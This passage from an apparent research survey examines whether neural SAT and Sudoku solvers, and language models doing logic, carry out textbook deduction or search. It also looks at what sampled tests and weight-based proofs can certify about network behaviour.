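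½ × (clauses it supports − violated clauses that contain it).

GSAT flips the variable for which this difference is lowest. Support is therefore part of both the gradient and GSAT's rule, so finding it in NeuroSAT doesn't show whether the network uses relaxation or local search. A gradient method moves all the variables a little, while GSAT flips one completely. NeuroSAT looks more like a gradient method early in a run, when many variables change together, and more like GSAT after iteration 30, when Shoham and colleagues counted fewer than two flips per iteration.

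Belief propagation is easier to tell apart, because it describes all solutions at once and not the current assignment. Consider the formula

(x ∨ y₁) (x ∨ y₂) (x ∨ y₃).

The formula (x or a) and (x or b) and (x or c) has nine solutions, and x is true in eight of them. Because the formula has no loops, belief propagation gives x the correct value of 8/9. The support of x, which is the number of clauses that only x satisfies, varies between solutions. It is three when x is true and the other variables are false, and zero when all four are true. A researcher could run a network from many random starts and compare the runs that end in these two solutions. If the network's stored confidence in x is much higher in the first solution, it follows support. If it is about the same in both, it behaves more like a belief.

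As of December 2026, no study seems to have tested these explanations against each other. The existing studies also examined different networks. Shoham and colleagues studied a NeuroSAT with 128 numbers per node, Hůla and colleagues a version with 16, and Mojžíšek and colleagues mostly networks trained to output assignments. Some of the disagreement could come from differences in what these networks learned.

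The best test of whether NeuroSAT uses support to decide which variables to flip would be an intervention inside a single network. A researcher could take a variable with support 0, move its vector to where variables with support 3 normally lie without changing its truth value, and let the network continue. If NeuroSAT does use support this way, the variable should keep its value for longer than similar variables whose vectors are moved the same distance in a random direction.

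## Do recurrent puzzle solvers deduce and search, or guess?

NeuroSAT and several newer networks built for Sudoku each apply one learned update repeatedly. Because they keep revising their answer, they look like solvers working through a puzzle. The best known of the Sudoku networks is the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025. It has 27 million parameters and combines two small transformers, one intended for slow planning and the other for fast, detailed work. After training on 1,000 puzzles and rearranged copies of them, it solved 55 per cent of the test puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard grids. According to Davis and colleagues, frontier language models now solve 44 to 68 per cent of these puzzles without special training.

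Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, examined how HRM gets its answers. They treat the two transformers as a single block F:

z ← F(z, x)

Here x is the puzzle and z is the network's internal state. After each pass through F, a readout turns z into a filled-in grid.

### Losing an answer by getting more clues

HRM's training corrects each pass separately and ignores how earlier passes shaped its input. The justification for this shortcut assumes that z stops changing once the grid is right. Ren and Liu found that a correct grid did stay correct on the hard test puzzles. But when they gave HRM almost complete grids, with only one row or one cell missing, it kept the right answer on only about 75 per cent of them. Sometimes it had the right grid after two passes and then changed it. In rarer cases, it never solved a puzzle with a single blank cell. HRM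 can also overwrite the given digits, because nothing in its design forces it to copy them.

Unit propagation fills a single blank cell in one round. It is also monotonic, so it never loses an earlier conclusion. HRM therefore can't be running it as a general procedure.

But HRM's failures on easy puzzles show little about how it handles hard ones, because it was trained only on hard puzzles, and a nearly full grid looks like none of them. When Ren and Liu added an easier copy of each training puzzle, with some blanks filled in, the failures on easy puzzles disappeared, but accuracy on the hard test puzzles rose only from 55.0 to 59.9 per cent. A more informative test would start from hard puzzles that HRM solves, reveal one more digit at a time, and record when HRM first gets a digit wrong.

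### Sudden jumps and false fixed points

Averaged over many puzzles, HRM's error falls smoothly from pass to pass. On a single puzzle, it drops quickly at first, stays level for many passes, and then suddenly falls to zero. The average looks smooth because the sudden drops come at different passes for different puzzles.

On some puzzles the jump never happens. The state may keep changing, or settle at a false fixed point, where F no longer changes it although the grid is wrong. Ren and Liu mapped the states around one puzzle's true and false fixed points. HRM reached the solution in one or two passes when it started nearer the true fixed point, but when it started nearer the false one, it stayed there for many passes or permanently.

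To see what was special about the false fixed point, they counted repeated digits:

E = sum over rows, columns and boxes u, and digits d, of max(0, n(d, u) − 1),

where n(d, u) is the number of times d appears in u. A valid grid has E = 0. On the way from the false fixed point to the true one, E first rose slightly and then fell to zero. Local search can get stuck in the same way, at a complete assignment that every small change makes worse. Ren and Liu say it would be premature to conclude that HRM minimises E.

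They conclude that HRM guesses, meaning it accepts the first fixed point it reaches. If so, more attempts should help. They relabelled the digits of each puzzle in several ways, had HRM solve every version and took a vote on the answers. They also took votes among ten copies of the network saved at different points in training.

| Change to HRM | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| None | 55.0% |
| Easier puzzles added to training | 59.9% |
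| Vote among saved copies | 64.2% |
| Vote among relabelled puzzles | 73.2% |
| Both votes | 85.4% |
| Both votes and easier training puzzles | 96.9% |

The gain from relabelling is good evidence against pure deduction. The rules of Sudoku don't depend on what the digits are called, so naked and hidden singles solve either every relabelled version of a puzzle or none.

The sudden jumps are weaker evidence, because a proper search would produce them too. A DPLL solver might make little progress until it guesses one of the backdoors that Giannoulis and colleagues found in nearly every puzzle, and then quickly complete the grid by filling in singles.

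"Guessing" also suggests more luck than the results show. The gain in the table required as few as nine relabelled versions of each puzzle. If each version had an independent 55 per cent chance of success, at least one would succeed on 99.9 per cent of puzzles. The actual accuracy of 73.2 per cent is far lower, even allowing for votes that go to a wrong grid, so HRM must fail on many of the same puzzles however the digits are relabelled. A blind guess at more than 50 cells would also essentially never be right. HRM guesses in the sense that it settles on a grid without reliably rejecting wrong ones, but the word doesn't describe how it computes that grid.

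### Failures that only needed more time

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which Jolicoeur-Martineau introduced in 2025, replaces HRM's two transformers with one two-layer network. It repeatedly updates a proposed solution and a separate working state, and normally stops after 16 steps. In *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026) let two trained versions run for 512 steps on 1,000 hard puzzles. The share solved rose from 59.2 to 87.5 per cent for the version with attention, and from 74.4 to 91.9 per cent for the version without it.

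The attention version of TRM left 408 puzzles unsolved after 16 steps and later solved 283 of them. Half of these took more than 62 steps. At step 16, the network's state was still changing a lot on these puzzles, so it had not settled on a wrong answer (a false fixed point). On the 125 puzzles it never solved, the state kept changing to the end. False fixed points therefore seem less important in TRM than in Ren and Liu's account of HRM. The difference may come from training, which in TRM accounts for how earlier updates within a step affect later ones.

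The extra time looks more like a search that finally reaches the right region than a long chain of small deductions. For 99.3 per cent of the puzzles solved late, the part of the state that holds the proposed solution changed more at the solving step than at any earlier step. The unsolved puzzles also had slightly lower difficulty ratings than the others. These results don't show what the network was searching through.

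*Universal Transformers Need Memory* (Sapunov, 2026) reports a smaller gain in a recurrent transformer trained with up to 18 steps. Running it for 36 steps raised accuracy from 52 to 66 per cent, and further steps lowered it slightly. Sapunov calls some of its attention heads "constraint propagators" because they link cells in patterns that resemble rows, columns and boxes. But any method of solving Sudoku has to compare cells in the same row, column or box, and an attention pattern doesn't show what a head does with the information.

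### Does solving time follow the deductions?

If a network makes one deduction after another, it should take longer on puzzles that need longer chains of deductions. Salvatori and Forasassi (2026), in *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth*, tested this with a predictive coding network. Such a network predicts the values in each layer from those in the layer before, and solves a puzzle by adjusting all the values to reduce the prediction errors. Salvatori and Forasassi joined the last layer to the first, so the adjustments can keep going round the loop.

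They measured each puzzle's chain depth with a reference solver that fills in all available naked and hidden singles in each round, or reveals one correct digit if there are none. In the standard network, puzzles with greater chain depth tended to take more sweeps round the loop to solve, with a rank correlation of ρ = 0.85 (1 would mean identical orderings).

This is the best evidence for stepwise deduction in any of these networks, but it is indirect. Puzzles with deep chains are probably harder in other ways too, so a method that gradually reduces conflicts might also take longer on them. A more direct test would compare the sweep at which each cell becomes correct with the round in which the reference solver fills it.

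Salvatori and Forasassi also built a recursive version, which starts a new round of adjustments from its previous answer. It has a tenth as many parameters but solved 85.7 per cent of puzzles, against 68.2 per cent for the standard network. Its solving time correlated much less with chain depth, at ρ = 0.32. But it solved 80 per cent of the puzzles in its first stage, and these all count as having the same solving time even though each stage contains many sweeps, so the weaker correlation doesn't mean that it makes fewer deductions.

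They also prove that if every function in the loop brings different inputs closer together, the network has exactly one fixed point for each puzzle. Such a network can't have competing true and false fixed points, but its only fixed point may still be a wrong grid.

### Eliminate, check, branch

Davis and colleagues' Lattice Deduction Transformer is much closer to a textbook solver. It keeps a candidate set for every cell and repeats these steps:

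1. The network reads the candidates and runs four attention layers 16 times. It gives each remaining candidate a confidence, scores the digits for each cell, and estimates how likely it is that the current state has no solution.
2. The solver removes every candidate with a confidence below 0.1.
3. If a cell has no candidates left, or the estimated probability of a conflict is above 0.6, the solver goes back to the original puzzle. If every cell has exactly one candidate and there is no conflict, it returns the grid.
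4. Otherwise, it picks a random undecided cell, keeps only the highest-scoring candidate there, and starts again from the first step.

The solver runs 64 such attempts in parallel. Before each call to the network, it randomly relabels the digits and rotates or reflects the grid, then reverses these changes afterwards. Only the candidates pass from one round to the next, so researchers don't need a probe to read the solver's state between rounds.

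The network has 800,000 parameters and learned from 1,000 puzzles and their rearranged copies. It solved 99.988 per cent of 422,786 test puzzles within 1,000 rounds, and 99.999 per cent within 10,000. Three trained networks together gave 4 wrong answers in 1.27 million attempts. In all other failures, the solver ran out of time and gave no answer. HRM and TRM, by contrast, returned a wrong grid whenever they failed.

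The conflict estimate accounts for much of this difference. When Davis and colleagues trained networks without it, the solver returned wrong grids for 300 of 409 puzzles and never timed out. The solver also guesses in step 4, but the network usually detects when a guess has failed.

The solver differs from the textbook algorithm in other ways. Sound deduction is always safe to repeat until nothing changes, but repeating this solver's deductions raised the share of wrong removals from 1.76 to 2.87 per cent and solved slightly fewer puzzles. Guessing in a cell with the fewest candidates, as Norvig's solver does, lowered accuracy from 99.9 to 96.0 per cent. Returning only to the state before the latest guess lowered accuracy to 79.5 per cent, partly because the solver could repeat the same guess. Ruling out the failed digit, as DPLL does, brought accuracy back to 99.0 per cent.

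### One pass inside a solver loop

A solver may have a search loop but hardly use it. In *Anatomy of a Sound Neural Reasoner*, Komissarov (2026) rebuilt the Lattice Deduction Transformer and gave its attention layers information about which cells share a row, column or box. Komissarov also added backtracking, a learned choice of where to guess, and a list of grids already found to be wrong. The solver returned a grid only after an exact checker approved it. AI agents wrote the code, ran the experiments and drafted the paper under Komissarov's direction.

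On 6 × 6 puzzles with 20 clues, the first pass left one candidate in every blank cell of all 180 test puzzles, so there was nothing left to search. Komissarov then tried 180 harder puzzles with 14 clues. The solver finished 137 and failed on 43. The first pass had removed a digit that belonged in the solution in all 43 failures and in none of the 137 successes. The same was true of two more trained networks, which had 49 and 38 failures.

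Part of this result follows from the design. The solver never restores a candidate that the network removes from the original puzzle, so a wrong first removal always leads to failure. The other part, that nothing else caused any failures, is an experimental finding.

Better search didn't help because every attempt began with the same puzzle and the same network, and therefore with the same wrong removal. Six combinations of search method and guessing rule all solved 76.1 per cent of the harder puzzles. Backtracking and the list of rejected grids only saved work, by reducing the number of wrong completed grids from 74,864 to 50.

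Lowering the confidence threshold from 0.1 to 0.02 prevented none of the wrong removals, so they were not borderline decisions. When Komissarov ran each pass on eight versions of the puzzle with different digit labels and removed a candidate only if all eight runs agreed, the solver finished all 180 puzzles. Eight identical runs made no difference to the wrong removals, so the gain came from the new labels. As in HRM, some of the network's conclusions depended on how the digits were labelled.

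The 6 × 6 results alone are weak evidence for one-pass solving, because there are only about fifty essentially different grids of that size and every test solution was a rearranged version of one from training. Komissarov's 9 × 9 puzzles had no such overlap. When training included random relabelling, the first pass reduced 94 to 96 per cent of the blank cells to a single candidate, almost always the right one, and the solver finished 96.5 per cent of the puzzles. Without relabelling, the network filled at least as many cells in its first pass, but only about 58 per cent of them correctly, and the solver finished at most one of the 180 puzzles.

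However, a single pass can include dozens of rounds of propagation, because on a 9 × 9 puzzle it applies four layers 16 times. In Davis and colleagues' experiments, networks trained to apply the layers only once per pass solved 47.9 per cent of puzzles instead of 99.9, and needed 169 calls per solved puzzle instead of about 4. Repeating the layers within a pass can therefore replace much of the search between passes.

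Komissarov also compared the network's removals of candidate digits with a textbook rule, plain constraint propagation from the filled cells. A network trained only on 4 × 4 and 6 × 6 puzzles made a single pass over partly solved 9 × 9 puzzles. It removed 59.7 per cent of the candidates it could have removed, and 97.7 per cent of its removals were correct. Propagation could make 98.3 per cent of the correct removals available. Among candidates that propagation could not remove, only a third of the network's removals were correct.

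Komissarov concludes that the network mainly carried over a learned form of constraint propagation. The network's behaviour matches propagation only partly at best, because it missed about 40 per cent of the removable candidates and made unsound removals, whereas propagation would have made none.

### Why search matters more on Sudoku-Extreme

Davis and colleagues' results look very different. On Sudoku-Extreme, the first deduction step solved only 2.5 per cent of puzzles after 1,000 training steps and 10.9 per cent after 4,000. The median solved puzzle took 1,142 successive passes after 1,000 training steps and 162 after 4,000.

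The puzzles probably account for much of the difference. Komissarov made puzzles by removing digits at random as long as the solution stayed unique. An ordinary backtracking solver needed no guesses on the median 6 × 6 puzzle and three on the median 9 × 9 puzzle. Sudoku-Extreme consists of puzzles chosen for their difficulty.

Komissarov's 9 × 9 networks also processed more training states, about 5.1 million compared with 2.0 million in Davis and colleagues' longer run. In both studies, the training target for a puzzle with one solution is the complete solution, even at the first step. Training therefore pushes the network towards solving the whole puzzle in one step, and the network gets closer to doing so on easier puzzles or with more training.

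The version of the original design that Komissarov used for comparison also left out random relabelling. In Davis and colleagues' solver, each new attempt starts with different labels, so it can avoid repeating an earlier wrong removal. Some of the benefit of their search loop therefore comes from repeating the first pass under new labels rather than from guessing and backtracking.

Guessing does affect the outcome on harder puzzles, though. When Davis and colleagues had the solver guess in the cell where the network was least certain, instead of in a random cell, accuracy fell from 99.9 to 90.9 per cent.

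Search also helped on Snowflake Sudoku, a variant played on joined hexagons. When a network was trained on puzzles of six to eight hexagons and tested on puzzles of nine or ten, a single pass solved 78.9 per cent and the full solver solved 99.4 per cent. When a network was trained on four to six hexagons and tested on seven to ten, search raised accuracy from 54.0 to 77.2 per cent, but the solver returned wrong answers for 15.8 per cent of the puzzles. So the conflict estimate works well on familiar puzzles but becomes unreliable on larger ones.

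### When the first pass has nothing to remove

One-pass deduction can't solve a graph colouring puzzle that has no starting colours. Each point gets one of three colours, and connected points must have different colours. Swapping two colours throughout a valid colouring gives another valid colouring, so every colour is possible at every point. Even the strongest sound deduction therefore rules out nothing at the start, and the solver has to guess.

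In Komissarov's experiment on random graphs with 40 points and an average of three connections per point, the first pass settled only 1.4 per cent of the points. Backtracking solved more problems than restarting did, by 2.9 percentage points averaged across three trained networks. The choice of where to guess also mattered, but the learned choice did no better than the textbook rule of picking a point with the fewest colours left.

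The training targets made this harder. Komissarov computed them from 12 sample solutions per graph, so the network learned to remove any possible colour that didn't appear in those samples. On denser graphs, with an average of four connections per node, the solver found no solutions. Using 48 samples raised its success rate to about 15 per cent, whereas allowing 12 times as much search raised it to at most 1.9 per cent. An ordinary backtracking program solved all of these problems, typically taking about a millisecond per problem.

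## Which deduction procedures have been found in language models?

A language model usually gets a problem as text, such as a list of rules and facts followed by a question, whereas the recurrent solvers received their puzzles as grids or graphs. The two standard procedures for answering such questions are forward chaining and backward chaining, and researchers have looked for both inside transformers.

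### Starting from the facts or from the goal

Suppose that "rain" and "frost" are facts, and that the rules are "rain and frost imply ice" and "ice implies closed". As clauses, this becomes

(rain) (frost) (¬rain ∨ ¬frost ∨ ice) (¬ice ∨ closed)

Forward chaining applies every rule whose premises are all known facts, adds the conclusions to the facts and repeats. Here it derives "ice" and then "closed". This is the same as unit propagation, because once rain and frost are true, "ice" is the only unassigned literal in its rule's clause. Rules with a single conclusion are Horn clauses, and correct answers on Horn clauses can't show whether a model uses unit propagation or a complete deduction procedure.

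Backward chaining starts from the question. To prove "closed", it looks for a rule with that conclusion, finds that it needs "ice", and then needs both "rain" and "frost". If every rule has one premise, this is unit propagation too. Assuming that "closed" is false forces ¬ice, and so on up the chain until one of these negations contradicts a fact. When a rule has two premises, the two procedures are no longer equivalent, because ¬ice alone doesn't determine which of "rain" and "frost" is false. Backward chaining then has to keep a list of goals, and if several rules lead to the same goal, it may have to try each one.

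Forward and backward chaining should leave different traces in a network. Forward chaining also derives facts that are irrelevant to the question. Backward chaining skips those facts, but it follows rules that could answer the question even when their premises are false.

### Weights that training did not find

*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested whether BERT, an early transformer language model, learns forward chaining from examples. The problems had 5 to 30 predicates, each rule had one to three premises, and answering took up to six reasoning steps.

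They first set the weights of a 12-layer BERT by hand, so that the first layer parses the text and each later layer performs one round of forward chaining. This network solved every problem and could have handled problems of up to ten steps. They then trained ordinary BERT models on 560,000 problems from each of two generators. One generator draws rules and facts at random and computes what follows. The other sets which predicates will be true, then draws rules that fit. Both can produce any problem of this type. The table gives the percentage of correct answers by number of steps.

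| Training problems | Test problems | 1 step | 3 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Labels first | 99.8 | 96.0 | 57.3 |
| Labels first | Labels first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.0 |
| Labels first | Rules first | 66.9 | 54.2 | 69.2 |
| Both | Labels first, with more alternative proofs | 97.2 | 80.3 | 55.2 |

The fourth row is the strongest evidence against a match with forward chaining. One sound round of forward chaining answers every one-step question, so a model that gets a third of them wrong isn't reliably performing even one round. The second row is more compatible with a partial match. That model may perform about three rounds and then rely on something else, but its answers alone aren't enough to tell.

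The number of rules is part of that "something else". Forward chaining is monotonic, so adding rules can make more predicates provable but never fewer. In the rules-first data, the answer was yes for about half of the problems with 38 rules and for 92.7 per cent of those with 80. When Zhang and colleagues balanced the data to remove most of this clue, accuracy on six-step problems from the other generator rose from 57.3 to 68.1 per cent. Removing several clues together quickly becomes impractical, because balancing one combination of three would have taken at least 55 times as much data.

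### More layers than rounds

*The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (Vompa and Tammet, 2026) used the same generators with better training. Vompa and Tammet added near-copies of problems, each with the opposite answer to the original, which cut the correlation between the number of rules and the answer from 0.28 to 0.02. They also trained each model both to answer directly and to write out the steps of forward chaining, while preventing the direct answer from using the written steps.

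Vompa and Tammet trained their models only on rules-first problems of up to six steps. On labels-first problems, an 8-layer model did clearly worse when it answered directly than when it wrote out the steps first. As they increased the number of layers to 128, the gap closed for problems of up to six steps. On longer problems, writing out the steps remained better.

A linear probe could also identify which predicates were provable, and was more accurate in deeper models. This held for predicates throughout the problem, as we would expect from forward chaining. But the hand-built BERT needed only about one layer per round, while these models needed many more. If they do chain forwards, they spread each deduction over several layers. The probes don't show that the final answer depends on the derived facts, and Vompa and Tammet warn that a model may have learned more than one algorithm.

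### Climbing a tree from the goal

The clearest match with backward chaining comes from a much smaller network. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer with one attention head per layer to find paths in 16-node trees. The input lists the tree's edges, then a goal and the root, and the network writes the path from the root to the goal. It got the whole path right for 99.7 per cent of new trees.

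The first layer copies the start of each edge to the position of its end, so one position holds the whole edge. It also copies the goal to the last position in the text. Each later layer then looks up the edge that ends at the current node and fetches the node where that edge starts. Five such layers can climb five edges, which is enough to find the next step if the goal is at most five edges away.

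Brinkmann and colleagues used causal scrubbing to test whether the attention head in layer ℓ only fetches the node ℓ − 1 edges above the goal. If so, the head's output should be interchangeable between trees that share that node. Swapping these outputs preserved close to 100 per cent of the network's performance on paths of up to five edges.

On longer paths, the account still fits the first four layers but not the last two. The network also climbs from other nodes and stores these partial paths at positions whose content it no longer needs, such as commas. It can then join a stored path to the one that starts from the goal. Replacing the stored paths with those from another tree had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away, almost none at five, and a large effect beyond that. The last two layers also favour the current node's children that aren't dead ends, a reasonable guess rather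 than a deduction.

The network closely matches backward chaining for up to five steps, but only in the algorithm's easiest case. Every node in a tree has one parent, so the network never has to choose between rules or prove two premises. Climbing the tree is also much easier than descending from the root, because each node can have two children.

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) found a different procedure in six-layer transformers trained on more general graphs. The network tracks all nodes at once, storing which others can be reached from each. Each layer joins known connections into longer ones, so the distance covered can double per layer, as it could in a network using the implication graph method. A model trained on searches of up to 12 steps also managed 13 and 14 steps, but no more. A model of the same design handled 20-step searches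 when its training data included them, so training rather than the number of layers set that limit.

Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, prove that suitable weights let a transformer with k ≥ 3 layers look ahead

1 + 2ᵏ⁻³

steps while searching a graph. For six layers that is nine steps, compared with the five that Brinkmann and colleagues' network climbs directly. A depth limit of one step per layer is therefore a property of what that network learned and not of transformers in general.

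### Finding a rule in Mistral 7B

Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *A Implies B*, studied a small transformer and pretrained language models on logic problems. In one example, the rules are "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", A and D are true, B is false, and the model must determine whether C is true. It has to write a short proof that begins with the relevant fact, so its first word should be "A".

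A three-layer transformer without MLPs, trained on a longer version of the task with two-step chains of rules, reached 100 per cent accuracy. After the second layer's attention, one direction in the activations indicates whether the question concerns the simple chain or the one with "and" or "or". Subtracting this direction on simple-chain questions made the network give the right first word for the other chain. Adding it on questions about the other chain redirected the third layer's attention as expected, but the network then gave the wrong first word more than 90 per cent of the time. The direction therefore controls what the third layer attends to but doesn't supply the answer.

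For the simple chain, a linear probe could read the answer after two layers with over 97 per cent accuracy. For the other chain, the first two layers produced only a partial answer, such as a true variable when the rule contained "or", and the third layer corrected it. Hong and colleagues say their evidence doesn't fully establish the exact algorithm.

In Mistral 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, researchers focused on the first word of the answer to one-rule problems with "or". The model answered 70 per cent of the "or" questions correctly. To find the attention heads involved, the researchers changed the question from C to E, which changes the correct first word from A to D, and patched heads between the two runs. They identified four groups of heads: one finds the rule the question is about, one moves that information to the end of the prompt, one attends to the relevant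 facts, and one selects the answer.

They then let only 14 heads respond to the original question and held all the others at the values they had for the changed question. The model's preference for A over D kept 98 per cent of its usual strength. When they left out any one of the four groups of heads, the model preferred D. When the model later writes out the rule in its proof, it uses the rule-finding and deciding heads again.

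The order from question to rule to fact resembles one step of backward chaining. A and D belong to different rules, so the 98 per cent mainly shows that these heads find the right rule. It doesn't show that they choose correctly between A and B, which depends on the meaning of "or". Hong and colleagues tested that choice separately by swapping the truth values of A and B. Patching what the fact heads read produced about 34 per cent of the full change in the answer, and patching the main decision head's query produced about 28 per cent. The evidence is therefore much stronger for how Mistral finds a rule than for how it applies one.

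Hong and colleagues also conclude that the pretrained models are "lazy", meaning that they do little with the rules and facts until they reach the question. But their main test couldn't have detected deductions made before the question. The two prompts are identical up to that point, so anything the model had already derived would be the same in both runs, and patching it would change nothing. A model that had already derived C by forward chaining could still use these heads to look up the fact its proof should begin with.

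Gemma-2-9B, another pretrained model, had the same four groups, and 13 of its heads preserved 94 per cent of the preference. The larger Gemma-2-27B had additional heads that attend to the words "and" and "or", but Hong and colleagues analysed it less thoroughly.

### Stages in newer models

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) covered more kinds of logic in Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The prompts gave the truth values of some variables, defined a new variable such as C = (¬A or ¬B), and asked for its value. Some problems needed an intermediate result. The models had to answer without writing any reasoning first.

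Averaging out the activations for one part of the prompt at a time showed that the facts mattered most in early layers, the logical expression in middle layers and the question in late layers. This order stayed the same when the expression came before the facts in the prompt. Disabling 64 heads that look up facts in Qwen3-14B lowered the probability of the right answer relative to the wrong one by 0.74, while disabling 64 heads with no assigned role had almost no effect. The roles were less distinct in Llama and Mistral.

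Almost any method of evaluating a logical expression would use the facts, the expression and the question in roughly this order, so the stages are weak evidence for any particular algorithm. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what the MLPs compute, and the models may well combine truth values there. They also analysed only the problems that a model answered correctly in both the original and an altered version. These made up about 75 per cent of problems for Qwen3 but only 35 to 40 per cent for Llama and Mistral with the facts first.

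None of these studies shows a full match between a large language model and a textbook deduction procedure. The best evidence covers parts of a single step, in models with at most 27 billion parameters. A researcher could run a stricter test on the two-step problems by patching in the opposite truth value for the intermediate variable, leaving the original facts alone, and checking whether the final answer changes as the logic requires.

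### What the models write

Models that reason in text before answering provide a different kind of evidence. *SATQuest* (2025), a benchmark of logic problems, includes transcripts of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B working on SAT formulas. In one, DeepSeek-R1 considers the clause (¬2 ∨ ¬9 ∨ 6) after setting variable 6 to false. Unit propagation would deduce nothing from this clause yet, because two of its literals are still unassigned. The model instead writes that variables 2 and 9 must both be false, treating "or" as "and".

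That error is a clear departure from unit propagation in the written steps, but it doesn't show which computation produced it. Correct steps wouldn't show which computation produced them either, and they don't for transformers trained on solver traces.

Scores on final answers reveal even less about the procedure a model uses. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested 101 models on generated problems, including SAT, Sudoku and logic grids, and checked the answers with conventional solvers. GPT-5's overall accuracy fell by 16.81 per cent without tools. With tools, a model can run code or call a solver, so the procedure that produced a correct answer may not be in the network.

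## What would a passed check certify for oversight?

If a network has passed the kinds of test described so far, how much someone can rely on it depends on whether the result comes from a sample of test inputs, a proof about the network's weights, or a check on each answer before anyone uses it.

### Zero errors in 80,000 samples

The cleanest result in Palumbo and colleagues' study of 2-SAT was for the parser in the network's first block. The clauses they read from the activations were correct for all 80,000 formulas in the test set, ignoring the order of the two literals in a clause. The test set was 40 per cent of the 200,000 formulas they had generated for the analysis. They still report a match error of 0.0000374 instead of zero, because a sample can't rule out rare disagreements.

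If the network and the hypothesis disagree on a share p of all inputs, the chance of seeing no disagreement in n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. The bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

For n = 80,000, this gives 0.0000374, or one input in about 26,700. If the true rate were any higher, the test would have found at least one disagreement more than 95 per cent of the time. A single disagreement would have raised the bound to about 4.7/80,000.

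A bound this low still allows many errors in heavy use. A network that handles a million formulas a day could disagree with the hypothesis 37 times a day. Showing that the disagreement rate is below one in a billion would take about three billion samples with no disagreements.

The samples also have to be new. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) searched a transformer the size of GPT-2 for a small circuit that chooses the right type of closing bracket. One circuit made no errors on the 256 prompts used to select it but got 9 of 256 new prompts wrong. A circuit selected on 512 prompts still got 1 of 256 new prompts wrong.

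Even with new samples, the bound applies to the average error rate over the test distribution. If a pattern occurs in one input in a million, a sample of 80,000 has only an 8 per cent chance of containing it, so a perfect score is almost no evidence of how the network handles it. If a pattern occurs in one input in a thousand, the sample contains about 80 cases, and 80 successes show only that the error rate on such inputs is below 3.7 per cent.

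The same problem arises when the mix of inputs in use differs from the mix in testing. If no input is more than w times as common in use as it was in testing, the error rate in use is at most w × ε. With w = 100, the parser's bound rises to 0.4 per cent. An attacker can send the same rare input every time, which makes w so large that the bound exceeds 1 and no longer limits the error rate.

There are about 850 million different sets of ten clauses on five variables. If all were equally likely in testing, the bound would allow disagreements on almost 32,000 of them, and an attacker needs only one. Although the network is tiny, it has too many possible inputs to test them all. The ten clauses can come in any order, as can the two literals in each, so each set can be written in 3.7 billion ways, each a different input to the transformer.

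### Proofs about the weights

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has run. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer, one attention head and no MLP. The 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, are few enough to run in full and compare the result with shorter proofs.

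The networks attend more to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives relative to the others by about 3.4. Gross and colleagues turned parts of this explanation into programs that compute a guaranteed minimum accuracy from a network's weights.

Because attention takes a weighted average, a network that is right on certain simpler sequences, with at most three distinct numbers, must also be right on sequences that mix those numbers. One program therefore checks only the simpler sequences, and assumes the worst-case order of the numbers. Shorter programs also assume the worst case for whole groups of smaller numbers, instead of checking them one by one.

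| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy, average over 151 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three distinct numbers | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.31% |
| Also group the smaller numbers | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less compute than the first, but it fails to prove the networks correct on up to 4.7 per cent of inputs, or nearly 800,000 sequences, even though they get almost all of these right.

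These proofs remain valid even if the explanation behind them is wrong. The program always returns a figure at or below the true accuracy, so a bad explanation only weakens the guarantee. Flexible alignment maps, by contrast, can make a false hypothesis look perfect.

However, a proof has to assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. When Gross and colleagues simplified several weight matrices separately, each simplification caused a small error. They had no short argument to show that the errors wouldn't reinforce one another, so they had to assume a worst case orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't accumulate, which would be a serious obstacle for networks with many layers.

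Proofs can also help researchers choose between explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studied networks that learn to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Two earlier papers had given different explanations of how such networks work, and Wu and colleagues couldn't get a useful guarantee from either.

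The researchers say the idealised network has the same margin between the right answer and its nearest rival for every input pair, so the program doesn't need to work out that margin separately for all 14,400 pairs. It then bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. This proof ran three times faster than checking every pair, and it guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks. For the other 55 per cent, either the explanation or the proof was inadequate.

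All these guarantees concern accuracy, but the method works for any property with a formal definition, including agreement with unit propagation. A proof of that kind would replace the sampled ε with a bound over every formula up to a given size. Nobody seems to have produced such a proof for a network trained on SAT or Sudoku.

### A proof for a larger model

Somani's proof involves a much larger network but a narrower claim. The task is to close a quotation with the same mark, single or double, that opened it. Somani first removed the layers that rescale activations in the trained model, to make proofs easier. When searches for small exact circuits in that model failed, Somani replaced selected attention heads with short symbolic programs that determine where to attend, then further trained only the parts attached to those programs.

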